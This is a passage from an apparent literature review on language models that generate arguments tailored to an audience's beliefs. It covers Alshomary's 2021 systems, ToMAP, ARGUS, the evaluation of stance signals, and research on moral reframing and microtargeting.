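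The last failure is that neither 2021 program has an input for the side the claim should take on the topic. The task definition lacks one too. A whaler who wants to win over environmentalists might need a claim that a regulated hunt does less harm than cattle farming, but can't ask either program for it. A 2020 generator by Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych already let users set both the side and the aspect of the topic to discuss, though only from a fixed set of topics and aspects.

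Neither program checks whether its claims are true. The full text on whaling describes it as "a very dangerous and cruel practice", which fits the user's stance, but also includes the unchecked claim that the animals are "eaten alive".

### Beliefs in the prompt

The simplest way to give a current language model an audience's beliefs is to write them into the prompt. A user might ask for a one-sentence claim in favour of regulated whaling, addressed to someone who supports environmental protection because they worry about emissions from farming. This request includes the side to argue, the person's stance and the reason for it, and could also include how strongly they feel, none of which fits into a row of digits or a word list.

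Alshomary suggested in 2023 that prompted large language models could replace the parts of his systems. In 2024, he, El Baff, Al Khatib and colleagues used instruction-following models to try to make ineffective arguments effective for readers with a particular ideology, such as American liberals or conservatives.

Prompting deals with most of the 2021 failures. There are no word lists to clean, the model can handle "not", and the user can choose the side. A capable model can also recognise that a stance on abortion has no bearing on whether aliens exist. But a prompt only gives the model the audience's stances, and the model may make little use of them.

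### Training a model to use what it knows about the reader

The most direct evidence comes from *ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025), short for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader. In psychology, "theory of mind" is the ability to work out what others think. ToMAP is a language model with 3 billion parameters that tries to persuade another language model to accept a claim. Before each turn, it lists three counterclaims the other model might hold. A separate classifier then reads the conversation so far and predicts how far the other model agrees with each one, on a scale from 0 to 4. ToMAP uses both the counterclaims and the predictions as input when it writes its turn. Han and colleagues had tried to get these predictions by prompting alone, but the results were unsatisfactory.

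They measured success by asking the model that played the audience how far it agreed with the claim, Q, and with its opposite, ¬Q, again from 0 to 4. Language models sometimes agree with both, so the researchers combined the answers:

S = 0.5 + (s(Q) − s(¬Q)) / 8

If the audience model gives the claim 1 and its opposite 3, S is 0.25. If both are 2 after the next exchange, S is 0.5. ToMAP learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward was the rise in S as a share of the largest possible rise, here 0.25 / 0.75, or a third. When S fell, the penalty was the fall as a share of the earlier S.

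Han and colleagues then tested how much the information about the audience helped, with and without this training. The figures below are average rises in agreement, in percentage points, after a conversation in which each side spoke three times.

| Persuader | Without audience information | With it in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (untrained) | 8.44 | 8.18 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.92 | 13.26 |
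| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.31 | 9.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.40 | 11.32 |
| GPT-4o | 10.17 | 11.69 |
| ToMAP (trained Qwen2.5-3B) | 14.47 | 19.19 |

The untrained models gained at most 1.5 points, and two lost a little, while the trained model gained almost 5. Even the untrained models' gains may have little to do with the audience information, because GPT-4o reached 12.10 when the researchers gave it none and just told it to think for longer. All these models are well behind current ones, which may make better use of such notes. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a model uses a description of the audience just because the prompt contains one.

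The kind of information also mattered. Han and colleagues trained a version that saw the three counterclaims but not the predicted attitudes towards them. Its average rise was 11.9 points, compared with 14.7 for a model trained by reinforcement learning without audience information. So a list of possible objections seems to have been worse than no list, and the benefit came from knowing which ones this audience held. Replacing the predictions with the audience's actual answers raised the average only from 19.2 to 19.4.

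These results are for persuading a language model, and they depend partly on which model is used. ToMAP was trained against Qwen2.5-7B. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the same persuader did slightly worse than the version without audience information, and against Phi-4 it barely beat the untrained model. A second ToMAP persuader, built on a Llama model, carried over better. Han and colleagues also had people read 100 of the conversations and guess the audience model's final opinion. Their guesses matched the model's own answer 78 per cent of the time, so the answers probably reflected what the model had written in the conversation, but this isn't evidence that a person would have changed their mind.

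Fine-tuning doesn't have to involve a simulated audience. Han and colleagues also trained a model on conversations in which it had succeeded. This raised the Qwen model's average against all three audience models from 11.8 to 12.5 points, compared with 17.5 for ToMAP. *Harnessing the Plug-and-Play Controller by Prompting* (2024) describes two further options. Prefix-tuning trains a set of numbers that goes in front of the text and leaves the model unchanged, but each new setting needs its own prefix. Other models are trained from the start to follow control codes, short labels for the kind of text to write, which takes large amounts of labelled text. Both options work best with a few fixed audiences, such as liberals and conservatives. They are poorly suited to stances on 48 issues, since even with only "for" and "against" there are 2⁴⁸ possible combinations, or about 280 trillion.

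### Choosing among several claims

A program can also write several claims and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a second model that scores texts, for instance by how well a claim fits the stated beliefs or how persuasive it is likely to be. This method works with any generator, including one that its users can't retrain.

The program can only choose from the claims the generator produces. If 5 per cent of them fit the audience, ten attempts have about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one that fits (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If half of them fit, ten attempts will almost always include one. Dathathri and colleagues found a similar difference when they let GPT-2 write freely and picked the text with the best score. The share of texts on the desired topic rose only from 11.1 to 15.8 per cent, because GPT-2 seldom wrote about the topic by itself. The share with the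 desired positive or negative tone, which is much more common in ordinary text, rose from 19.3 to 41.5 per cent. Combining steering with choosing raised that share to 73.7 per cent.

Selection therefore works best when the prompt is already good. It also reproduces the scoring model's faults. For example, a scoring model that rewards any mention of the audience's concerns would have scored highly the claim about abortion that the 2021 program generated for the topic of murder.

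### Working out the reader's beliefs before writing

*ARGUS* (Hu, 2026) presents a system, built on existing language models, that describes the audience in a separate step. The system first analyses the proposition and, if necessary, searches the web for background. A "Theory-of-Mind Reasoner" then describes the audience: its fears and hopes, up to five positions it holds and the reason for each, its values, and ways to connect the argument to those values. A planner uses this description to divide the argument into two to four parts. It decides whether each part should rely mainly on logic, emotion, credibility or evidence, and notes the objection the reader is likely to raise. The system then writes the text and revises it up to twice.

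In one of Hu's examples, ARGUS must defend the claim that autonomous cars have safety algorithms. The reasoner predicts that sceptics will dismiss "safety algorithm" as a marketing phrase. The plan therefore opens by defining the term as software that detects danger and reduces harm, then describes features that people can test, such as automatic emergency braking. An argument that began with accident statistics would not have answered that objection.

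ARGUS takes the side as an input and works with beliefs about the topic itself, so it avoids relying on stances on big issues, which are usually irrelevant to the topic. ToMAP's counterclaims have the same advantage. But ARGUS has no record of any actual audience. Its reasoner receives the proposition, the background material and the fact that the audience takes the opposite side, and infers the rest. Hu acknowledges that the resulting picture of the audience is plausible but unverified.

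Hu mostly tested how language models judge the quality of the arguments. In one test, GPT-5.4 played a sceptical reader and rated how far each argument had changed its view, from 1 to 10. With GPT-5-mini as the writer, ARGUS averaged 7.75 and a single plain prompt averaged 7.35. Three students who ranked arguments on 30 propositions also preferred ARGUS on average, though their rankings agreed only weakly. When Hu removed one component at a time, the system did worse without the audience description, worse still without the planner, and worst without the revision step. The audience description therefore seems to help, but accounts for only part of the advantage. The revision step also aims to meet criteria much like those of the judging model, which may inflate the system's scores.

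### What the newer methods leave unsolved

The four ways of supplying beliefs can be combined, and each has a different weak point:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | A written account of the audience | The model may make little use of it |
| Fine-tuning | Many examples, or an audience that gives feedback | Habits that suit the training audience may not suit others |
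| Choosing among candidates | A model that scores claims | It can't find a claim that the generator never writes |
| Modelling the reader first | A record of beliefs, or a guess at them | A wrong guess shapes the whole argument |

All of them still have trouble producing true claims. ARGUS looks up evidence for its plan, but Hu found that it failed most sharply when instructed to argue against the evidence. Revising the text can't fix this when the facts needed to support the argument don't exist.

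The other remaining problem is stereotyping, which better writing may make harder to notice. A model that receives only a stance has to fill in reasons that are typical of people who hold it. Li and colleagues' chatbot made a similar kind of guess, which they considered useful. If one speaker with a British way of writing had said that they lived in the UK, the chatbot could give the same answer for another speaker who wrote similarly. Such guesses are often right about where people live, but they are riskier about convictions. For the statement that hate speech is free speech, ARGUS described supporters as proud of the American constitution and tired of political correctness. Some supporters fit that description, but others belong to minorities and expect the police to use hate speech laws against them. An argument that eases the first group's worries could easily miss the second group's.

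The word lists of 2021 were too crude to create a convincing imaginary conservative or environmentalist, and any reader could see their mistakes. A current model can write a fluent claim for such a character, but the text won't show that the actual reader holds the same stance for a different reason. If the reader has never written that reason down, a program could at least ask for it before writing the claim.

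## Testing whether the claims carry the beliefs

In 2021, Alshomary and colleagues ran their programs with and without the users' stances to see whether the claims differed. They compared the claims with ones the users had written, trained software to guess the users' stances from the text, and paid people to make similar guesses. Most of the differences were small, but some of the tests could hardly have detected a success, because even the users' own claims scored close to chance.

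### Overlap with the users' own claims

The researchers first measured how far each generated claim matched the wording of the user's own claim on the same topic. BLEU, a score that comes from machine translation, starts from the share of generated words that also occur in the reference text and marks down texts that are too short:

BLEU-1 = p₁ · min(1, e^(1 − r/c))

Here p₁ is the share of matching words, c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the reference. BLEU-3 usually also counts matching runs of two and three words. METEOR, a related score, accepts word stems and synonyms as matches and gives more weight to how much of the reference the generated text covers.

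Suppose a user wrote "whaling should be banned because it is cruel". The generated claim "whaling is a cruel practice" shares three of its five words with that sentence and scores about 33 per cent on BLEU-1 after the deduction for length. "Whaling should not be banned" shares four of its five words and scores about 44 per cent, although it takes the opposite side.

| Program | BLEU-1 | BLEU-3 | METEOR |
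|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM network, no stances | 18.2% | 0.44% | 16% |
| LSTM network, with stances | 18.4% | 0.46% | 16% |
| GPT-2, no stances | 9.6% | 0.26% | 8% |
| GPT-2, with stances | 12.0% | 0.16% | 11% |

The LSTM network was trained on debate.org claims, which probably explains why its claims resemble them more. Adding the users' stances made almost no difference to its scores. The GPT-2 program gained 2.4 points on BLEU-1 and 3 on METEOR but seems to have scored lower on BLEU-3. Alshomary and colleagues reported the two gains as statistically significant and did not comment on the loss. Steering could plausibly cause such a loss, since promoting single words can break up ordinary phrases. But longer matches were so rare for every program that the drop may come from a small number of phrases.

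Even the gain is hard to attribute to beliefs, because the GPT-2 version without stances had no word lists at all. Any list of debating vocabulary might have raised the overlap, and so might longer claims. A better comparison would have been to steer GPT-2 with the word lists for a user with the opposite stances. If those claims had matched the original user's wording just as well, the beliefs would not explain the gain.

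### Guessing the stances with software

To look for the beliefs more directly, the researchers trained classifiers to predict a user's stance on each of the 48 big issues. For abortion, they took the claims a program had generated for users with a stated stance on abortion, whatever the claims were about. They trained a simple linear model on most of these claims to learn which words went with which stance, then had it predict the stance behind the rest. The model weighted words by TF-IDF, which counts a word more heavily if it is frequent in one text and rare in the others.

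Averaged over the 48 issues, the classifiers were right about 50 per cent of the claims GPT-2 generated without conditioning and 54 per cent of those it generated with conditioning. For the LSTM network, the figures were 50 and 51 per cent. The classifiers were right about 52 per cent of the claims the users had written themselves.

Chance level is probably 50 per cent. The authors don't say whether they used equal numbers of supporters and opponents, but equal numbers would give even totals, and the training and test counts they published for the ten most common issues are all even.

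Conditioning GPT-2 improved accuracy on 33 of the 48 issues. If accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall on each issue, 33 or more improvements would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so some effect is likely. The issues aren't independent, though, since the same users and claims recur across them. Conditioning the LSTM network improved accuracy on only 21 issues. Results also varied widely by issue. Conditioning GPT-2 raised accuracy from 48 to 58 per cent for abortion but lowered it from 54 to 45 per cent for gay marriage.

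The figure for the users' own claims shows how little this test could detect. The users held these stances, so if beliefs shape what people write, a good test should find traces of them. But most debate.org topics have nothing to do with any given big issue. The classifiers also had little training data, with one extracted sentence per argument and about 1,100 to 2,200 sentences for each of the common issues.

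Later work on the same website suggests that both problems mattered. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* tests an easier task, telling Republicans from Democrats by a single debate argument. The best conventional classifier had an F1 score of 0.612 and GPT-4o had 0.647, against about 0.5 for random guessing. A conventional classifier can therefore detect some signal when it is trained on whole arguments, but even GPT-4o, a much stronger model, gets limited information from one text. GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the arguments it was most confident about and around 0.5 on those it was least confident about, so some arguments contain a good deal of information about the writer's politics and others almost none.

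More surprisingly, the conditioned GPT-2 claims did better than the users' own. GPT-2 had no deeper knowledge of these beliefs than the people who held them, but it was given word lists that were the same for every supporter of a given cause. A classifier that weighs words is well suited to detecting those lists, even when the words have no sensible connection to the belief. "Homemade" was on the list for supporters of abortion, so a classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of support. The 54 per cent is evidence that the lists slightly affected the claims' vocabulary, but not that the claims expressed the beliefs.

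### Guessing the stances with human readers

For the human tests, the researchers used only the GPT-2 program, whose claims they found more fluent and informative. They began by rating its word lists for the ten most common big issues:

| Words on the list | Pro lists | Con lists |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, right stance | 40% | 28% |
| Relevant, could fit either stance | 36% | 34% |
| Relevant, wrong stance | 10% | 2% |
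| Irrelevant | 14% | 36% |

On average, about ten of the 25 words on a full pro list were usable, and about seven of the 25 on a full con list. These ratings are approximate because two of the researchers rated only three issues independently, with a kappa of 0.45, and one of them then rated the other seven alone. The team kept only the usable words for a second, hand-cleaned version of the program.

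They then chose 90 cases in which the topic was connected to a big issue. In 30, the topic was the big issue itself. In another 30, a stance on one would probably affect the stance on the other, and in the last 30 it possibly would. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk read each claim and judged whether its author was for or against the big issue, or said they couldn't tell. The table gives the majority verdicts. Its last column, recomputed from the published percentages, leaves out the undecided cases.

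| Source of the claims | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Correct among decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no stances | 44% | 34% | 22% | 56% |
| GPT-2, automatic word lists | 37% | 32% | 31% | 54% |
| GPT-2, hand-cleaned lists | 45% | 26% | 28% | 63% |
| Debate.org users | 42% | 30% | 28% | 58% |

With 90 claims, one percentage point is about one claim. The best version of the program got about one more correct verdict than the version without beliefs. It also got about seven fewer wrong verdicts, but mostly because more verdicts were undecided. The cleaned lists seem to have made the claims less misleading without making many more of them revealing.

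Chance could explain even the more impressive-looking rise, from 56 to 63 per cent among the decided cases, because samples of roughly 70 and 64 claims often differ by that much. The paper gives no significance test for the crowd study. The samples may also have been slightly smaller than planned, since some of the published percentages are impossible with 30 claims per group (35 per cent would be ten and a half claims). The researchers may have dropped cases in which the three workers gave three different answers.

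The version without stances was right in 56 per cent of decided cases, although it had no information about the user. This could be luck, or the workers may have tended to guess the more popular side of an issue, which would be right more often than not. So a score slightly above 50 per cent isn't evidence that a claim carries a belief.

### How the topic affects the result

The share of correct verdicts among decided cases depends on how closely the topic is related to the big issue. These figures, again recomputed from rounded percentages, may be off by about a point:

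| Source of the claims | Topic is the issue | Stance probably related | Stance possibly related |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no stances | 50% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-2, automatic word lists | 48% | 59% | 50% |
| GPT-2, hand-cleaned lists | 62% | 69% | 58% |
| Debate.org users | 48% | 70% | 59% |

When users wrote about the big issue itself, such as abortion, readers who guessed their stance were right only 48 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The samples are small, but the result is odd because this should have been the easiest case. The software that reduced each argument to one sentence may have picked sentences that don't show the author's side, and some users may have argued for a side they hadn't declared in their profile. Whatever the cause, the human claims are a poor standard for the programs, because a program that equals them here does no better than chance.

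The middle column matters most because there the program must use a belief about one subject to write about another. Alshomary and colleagues write that on these topics both conditioned versions outperformed the one without stances, "with percentages of 59% and 68%". The 68 per cent leaves out undecided cases. By the same measure, the version without stances scored 64 per cent, better than the version using the automatic lists and only slightly worse than the one using the cleaned lists. If undecided cases are included, both conditioned versions lead, with 59 and 61 per cent against 55, a difference of about one or two claims out of 30.

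The workers also rated how informative each claim was about its topic, from 1 to 3. The version without stances averaged 1.8, the automatic lists 2.1, and both the cleaned lists and the human claims 2.0. Where the topic was probably related to the issue, the automatic lists raised the average from 1.9 to 2.5, perhaps because the stances supplied material for the claims. In the whaling example, GPT-2 without stances generated the claim that whaling is a sport because it takes "physical exertion and skill", while with the list for an environmentalist it generated text about cruelty and harm to nature. But when the topic was the big issue itself, the workers rated the version without stances higher, 2.5 against 2.3. A claim can also be informative without fitting anyone's beliefs.

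Two of the published errors show how hard the verdicts are to interpret. In the first, the claim drifted from legalising murder to abortion. The workers had to say what stance it showed on the death penalty, and most were undecided, which seems right. The program had received all of the user's stances, so the claim may have correctly expressed the one on abortion, but nobody asked the workers about that. The second claim described what abortion rights groups believe, and most workers were undecided even though the question was about abortion itself. The study counts both as undecided, though the first may partly be the fault of the question.

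### Was it only the word lists?

Alshomary and colleagues blame the program's "low effectiveness" on noise in the automatic word lists, and say that removing the noise reduced the problem. This fits the results for the two conditioned versions, where cleaning the lists raised correct verdicts from 37 to 45 per cent and lowered wrong ones from 32 to 26 per cent. The version with automatic lists received fewer correct verdicts than the version without lists, so the noisy lists probably did some harm.

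However, cleaning also shortened the lists from 25 words to an average of seven or ten, so some of the improvement may have come from steering with fewer words. The researchers could have checked this by testing short lists of words drawn at random from the originals.

A good explanation for why the automatic lists failed does not show that the clean ones succeeded. The clean lists look like a clear improvement over the automatic ones, but they gained only about one correct verdict over using no beliefs. The authors take the 45 per cent correct and 26 per cent wrong to show that beliefs can be encoded in argumentative text. That is possible, and the whaling claim is a fair example, but the version without stances already had 44 per cent correct. The crowd study supports only the weaker conclusion that clean lists sometimes help.

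### Sounding like an audience and persuading it

Even a high score on these tests would not have shown whether the claims persuade their audience. The reference claims came from the people who held the beliefs, so a program scores well by writing what those people would write. The whaler's claim that a regulated hunt does less harm than cattle farming is the kind needed to persuade an environmentalist, but it would score poorly on BLEU and METEOR because it would overlap little with anything an environmentalist had written about whaling.

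Guessing stances from the text has a milder version of the same problem. A reader might see that the whaler's claim appeals to people who care about the environment, but could just as well conclude that its author doesn't care much about it. Participants in the crowd study were asked what the author believed. For persuasion, it would be more useful to ask which listeners' concerns the claim addresses, and then test it on those listeners.

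Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, tested whether messages are more persuasive when they sound like their audience. They had GPT-4 write messages for and against positions on vaccine mandates, deportations and whether American elections are rigged. Some prompts told the model to adopt the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans without naming the party. Across 4,955 participants, messages in the voice of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than ordinary GPT-4 messages. On a 100-point scale, the party voice added about 1.2 points when the message argued for a position and took away about 1.3 when it argued against one, but neither difference was statistically significant.

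The party voices were weak, which limits what the experiment can show, because more convincing ones might have had more effect. Participants recognised the intended party only 46 per cent of the time. They had six options, two for each party, so guessing at random would be right a third of the time. But they also attributed many of the ordinary messages to a party. According to the study's supplementary materials, having GPT-4 play a Democrat raised the share of readers who thought a Democrat had written the message from 44.8 to 51.1 per cent, and having it play a Republican raised the corresponding share from 35.4 to 41.6 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what partisans believe, or reduced each party to an off-putting stereotype.

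In another experiment, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025, *Beyond One-Way Influence*) assigned GPT-4o a side on each of 50 controversial topics. Two of the researchers read the resulting arguments and identified the assigned side every time. Participants faced arguments against their own position and hardly changed their opinions. The experiment concerned the side of the debate, not the audience's wider beliefs, but it confirms that an argument can make its position clear without moving readers towards it.

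Asking readers which argument they find more persuasive doesn't avoid the confusion either. Hu points out, in discussing the human ratings of ARGUS, that annotators can easily mistake an argument they already agree with for a persuasive one. This favors claims that sound like their audience, since the audience presumably agrees with them already.

### The same test with current models

Current language models are far better at expressing a stance, at least when told which one to take. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a proposition and a position on it, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". Each model wrote an argument, and a separate call to the same model read the argument and guessed the position. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each position on 112 propositions.

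GPT-5.4 recovered the exact position in only 59 per cent of cases. About four-fifths of the errors concerned only the strength of the position, and most of the others were neutral positions that came back as taking a side:

| Assigned position | Exact position recovered by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

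The position flipped to the other side in 1.8 per cent of all cases, or about 2.3 per cent if we exclude neutral positions, which can't flip. Almost none of the non-neutral positions became neutral, so GPT-5.4 gets about 98 per cent of them right if the only question is whether the author is for or against, as it was in 2021. The usual error was to turn mild agreement or disagreement into strong agreement or disagreement. This could matter for tailored claims, because a moderate audience might receive a claim written for people with strong views.

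Some of that exaggeration may come from the model that labels the text. In a small check on one proposition, that the use of AI should be abandoned, nine people labelled 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments. Where the assigned position was "disagree", most readers didn't see strong disagreement, but the model consistently labelled the arguments that way. Where it was "agree", the people read all 20 arguments as disagreeing, so GPT-5.4 had failed to express the assigned position. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work and giving it more reasoning effort raised the share of exact matches across the 112 propositions from 59 to 78 per cent.

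Liu, Bien and colleagues also noticed that models sometimes misclassify a cautious argument, which acknowledges the other side, as an opposing one. Claims for a doubtful audience are often cautious in this way, so an automatic test may give some of the most suitable ones low scores.

Correlations alone can also miss exaggeration. *Belief Engine (2026)* describes a finer test, in which a model writes from 21 positions between −1 and +1 and a judge scores each text without knowing its assigned position. The test reports both the correlation between the assigned and judged positions and the slope of the line relating them. If the judge scored every text at twice its assigned strength, the correlation would still be perfect, but the slope would be 2 instead of 1.

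Models are worse at representing people whose views don't fit a stereotype. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) described people by a demographic label and a stance, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. When political descriptions fit the stereotype, 92.5 per cent of the statements from seven models supported the assigned stance, compared with 75.9 per cent when they went against it. Even GPT-3.5, the best of the models, fell from 100 to 83.5 per cent. These models are old, and newer ones may have closed the gap. But people who don't fit the stereotype are common. In the survey data that the researchers used, 44.5 per cent of self-identified liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. A generator that gets these people's individual stances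 wrong loses the advantage of using stances.

The tools for reading stances have also improved. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data? (2025)* reports an F1 score of 0.81 for two recent models that classified documents by their stance on policy issues. In the study by Liu, Diab and Fried, GPT-4 agreed closely with crowd workers, with a kappa of 0.81 on 1,200 statements. Overall ratings by model judges are more disputed. *Do LLMs Understand Personality? (2026)* criticises judges that give a single verdict on whether a text fits a character, and instead infers the character from separate evidence about content, attitude and style. *Back in Style (2026)* calls for measures that give the same result every time and show where a text goes wrong. The 2021 classifier did give the same result every time, but it was too crude to be much use.

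*Point of Order (2025)*, a paper on simulated speakers in civic meetings, separately measures whether a text could plausibly come from a particular speaker and whether it is distinctive enough to tell that speaker from the others present. "Whaling is cruel" is plausible for an environmentalist, but also for many people who have never thought of themselves as one. A bland claim can be plausible for everyone without using the audience's beliefs, and only a test of distinctiveness would catch this.

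If researchers repeated the 2021 crowd study with a current model, readers would probably identify the stance much more often when the topic was the big issue itself. I expect a smaller improvement on related topics such as whaling, since a sensible claim may draw on a belief without revealing it. The tests of assigned stances give only indirect evidence, because in those tests the model is given a position on the subject it writes about, while belief-based generation requires it to apply a belief about one subject to another.

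A good modern program might still average close to 50 per cent in the classifier test across all topics and all 48 issues, though. Most topics have no connection to a given issue, so a claim that stays on its topic won't reveal the user's stance on that issue. A much higher average could even be a bad sign, because a program can reveal everyone's stance on abortion by mentioning it in claims about unrelated topics, such as aliens. A better test would use only related topics and generate each claim twice, once with the user's stances and once with the opposite ones, arguing the same side of the debate both times. Readers who knew the user's stances would then try to pick the claim written for that user.

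## Why a matching claim might change a mind, and why it might not

According to *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025), a message that conflicts with people's beliefs can seem disagreeable or even threatening, so they may argue against it and resent the attempt to persuade them. A claim that starts from something they accept should meet less resistance. For example, a whaler who tells environmentalists that a regulated hunt does less harm than cattle farming is asking them to change their view of whaling, but not to give up their concern for nature.

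Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, add a reason why such a claim might do more than avoid irritation. If an argument for the other side rests on the listener's own values, those values conflict with the listener's opinion. Changing one opinion is easier than changing one's basic values, so the opinion should be what changes.

### Moral reframing

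The best-known test of this idea is moral reframing, which means arguing for a position in terms of moral values the audience already holds. In an influential set of experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it on four political positions, including support for universal healthcare, military spending and same-sex marriage. They expected liberals to respond to arguments about care and fairness, and conservatives to respond to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity. Jansson and Strimling think the results support moral reframing but are mixed across the four positions. They also think the experiments left open whether arguments about care and fairness persuade conservatives too, because Feinberg and Willer did not design them to test this.

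Feinberg and Willer also found that people seldom reframe arguments without prompting. Even when offered a cash prize for being persuasive, most argued from their own values. So if reframing works, a program that does it reliably would have an advantage over many human debaters.

*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* later extended the method to arguments against Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. An argument that appealed to loyalty reduced conservatives' support for Trump more than one that appealed to fairness, and a fairness argument reduced liberals' support for Clinton more than a loyalty argument. But in the second of the two studies, the difference in how liberals and conservatives responded to the two kinds of argument was not statistically significant for two of the three outcomes and was borderline for the third.

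Jansson and Strimling tested the theory on nine issues, which gave them a steadier measure than a single issue would. They recruited Americans online in 2018 and asked how much they agreed with nine positions, on a scale from −100 to 100. A week later, participants answered again. One randomly chosen group saw no arguments, another read an argument appealing to loyalty, authority or purity before each question, and a third read one appealing to care or fairness. All the arguments supported the stated position. After attention checks, 375 people remained.

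| Average change in agreement | No argument | Loyalty, authority or purity | Care or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |

People who read nothing became slightly less favourable. Compared with them, conservatives moved 8.0 points after the loyalty, authority and purity arguments and 9.2 after the care and fairness arguments. For liberals, the effects were −2.2 and 8.9 respectively. An effect of 9 points is small on a 200-point scale, but each argument was only a few sentences long.

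The liberals' results fit the case for matching. The conservatives' results support it less, since both kinds of argument moved them. Jansson and Strimling had expected this, because conservatives endorse all five moral foundations. In the researchers' view, the arguments worked when they fitted their readers' values.

The results for individual participants support that interpretation. A questionnaire scored participants' moral values from 0 to 5. Among people who read the care and fairness arguments, each extra point of support for those values went with 10.7 more points of opinion change. Among those who read the other arguments, each extra point for loyalty, authority and purity went with 6.9 more. Once the analysis included these scores, knowing whether someone was liberal or conservative did not detectably improve predictions of opinion change. However, the researchers could not assign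 values at random, so people with high scores may have differed in other ways that made them easier to persuade.

The arguments also differed in more than their moral values. The purity argument for universal healthcare called it "a way of purifying America from some of its most infectious diseases". A liberal might dislike that phrase because it sounds hostile to the sick, whatever they think of purity. Because the experiment used only one argument of each kind per issue, it can't fully separate the effect of the value from the effect of its wording.

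Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, drew a more sceptical conclusion from large randomised survey experiments across several elections and policy issues. The differences between groups that moral reframing predicts were "at best unreliable", and the results varied by issue. Moral reframing probably works for some arguments on some issues, but nobody can reliably predict which ones.

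### Evidence from online arguments

Durmus and Cardie studied votes on debate.org, where people argue for their own reasons. Readers' political and religious ideology had more influence on their votes than the debaters' language did. This shows that an analysis of persuasive language should account for who is reading. But a reader who votes for the debater on their own side may not have changed their mind.

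Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, had a better sign of changed minds. They studied ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. A poster who changes their view awards the successful commenter a "delta". The researchers used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as achievement or concern for humanity, each person endorsed or rejected. They then measured the distance between poster and commenter:

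M = (1/n) Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

Here n is the number of values that both people addressed, aₖ is 1 if the poster endorsed value k and 0 if they rejected it, and bₖ is defined the same way for the commenter. If both addressed the same four values and disagreed about one, M is 0.25.

When the distance over a whole conversation was one standard deviation greater, the odds of a delta were about a third lower (the coefficient was −0.38, and e^−0.38 is 0.68). The distance in the first exchange was not significantly related to success. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh consider this pattern consistent with value reframing, in which commenters gradually emphasise what matters to the poster.

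Persuasion could also have produced the alignment, rather than the other way round. The measure for the whole conversation includes what the poster wrote later, and a poster who is being persuaded may start to voice the commenter's values. Successful conversations were also longer, averaging 3.8 comments against 2.6 in unsuccessful ones, and the researchers chose not to adjust for length because it might be part of how persuasion works.

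A second analysis avoids this problem by taking the commenter's usual values from their other conversations. The relation remained but was much weaker, and each additional standard deviation of distance from the poster's values went with about 8 per cent lower odds of a delta. But commenters choose which posts to answer, and someone who shares the poster's values may also know the subject better or write more sympathetically. Also, 226 commenters who had won at least three deltas were no closer to their posters' values, on average, than 226 who had won none.

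*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports an experiment that measured people's beliefs before and after they read arguments chosen by the researchers. Participants read a balanced summary of an issue, a factual exchange from an online forum or an emotional one. Software predicted how much their beliefs would change more accurately when it also had data on their personalities. For the emotional exchanges, adding personality raised its F1 score from 0.44 to 0.56. But these predictions don't show that a different argument would have moved a person less, because an open-minded person might respond well to any argument.

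Jansson and Strimling assigned people at random to matching and non-matching arguments. None of these studies did, so they don't show that matching causes persuasion.

### The case that everyone moves together

A large body of research on political advertising doesn't fit the case for matching well. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, summarises the usual finding as "small and uniform effects". The political scientist Alexander Coppock has defended a broader version of this view, which he calls persuasion in parallel. He argues that people on both sides of an issue move towards a message by similar amounts. For example, a liberal and a conservative who read the same case for a tax increase would both become slightly more favourable to it, and the liberal would still support it more than the conservative.

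This can happen even if both of them take their existing beliefs fully into account. According to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence,

new odds = old odds × L

where L is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose one reader gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true and another gives it 80 per cent. They read a report for which both accept an L of 1.5. The first reader's odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, which is a probability of 27 per cent. The second reader's odds rise from 4 to 6, or 86 per cent. They still disagree, but they have moved in the same direction by 7 and 6 points.

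Matching should matter when readers disagree about L. People can similarly differ over how much a moral argument counts, though it isn't evidence in quite the same sense. A purity argument has an L of 1 for someone who gives purity no moral weight, so it doesn't change their mind. If the argument also makes its author look bigoted, L may be below 1 and the reader may move away from its conclusion. So the two camps may be describing different kinds of message. Evidence that a policy creates jobs counts in its favour for nearly everyone who wants more jobs, but an appeal to sacred tradition counts for only some people.

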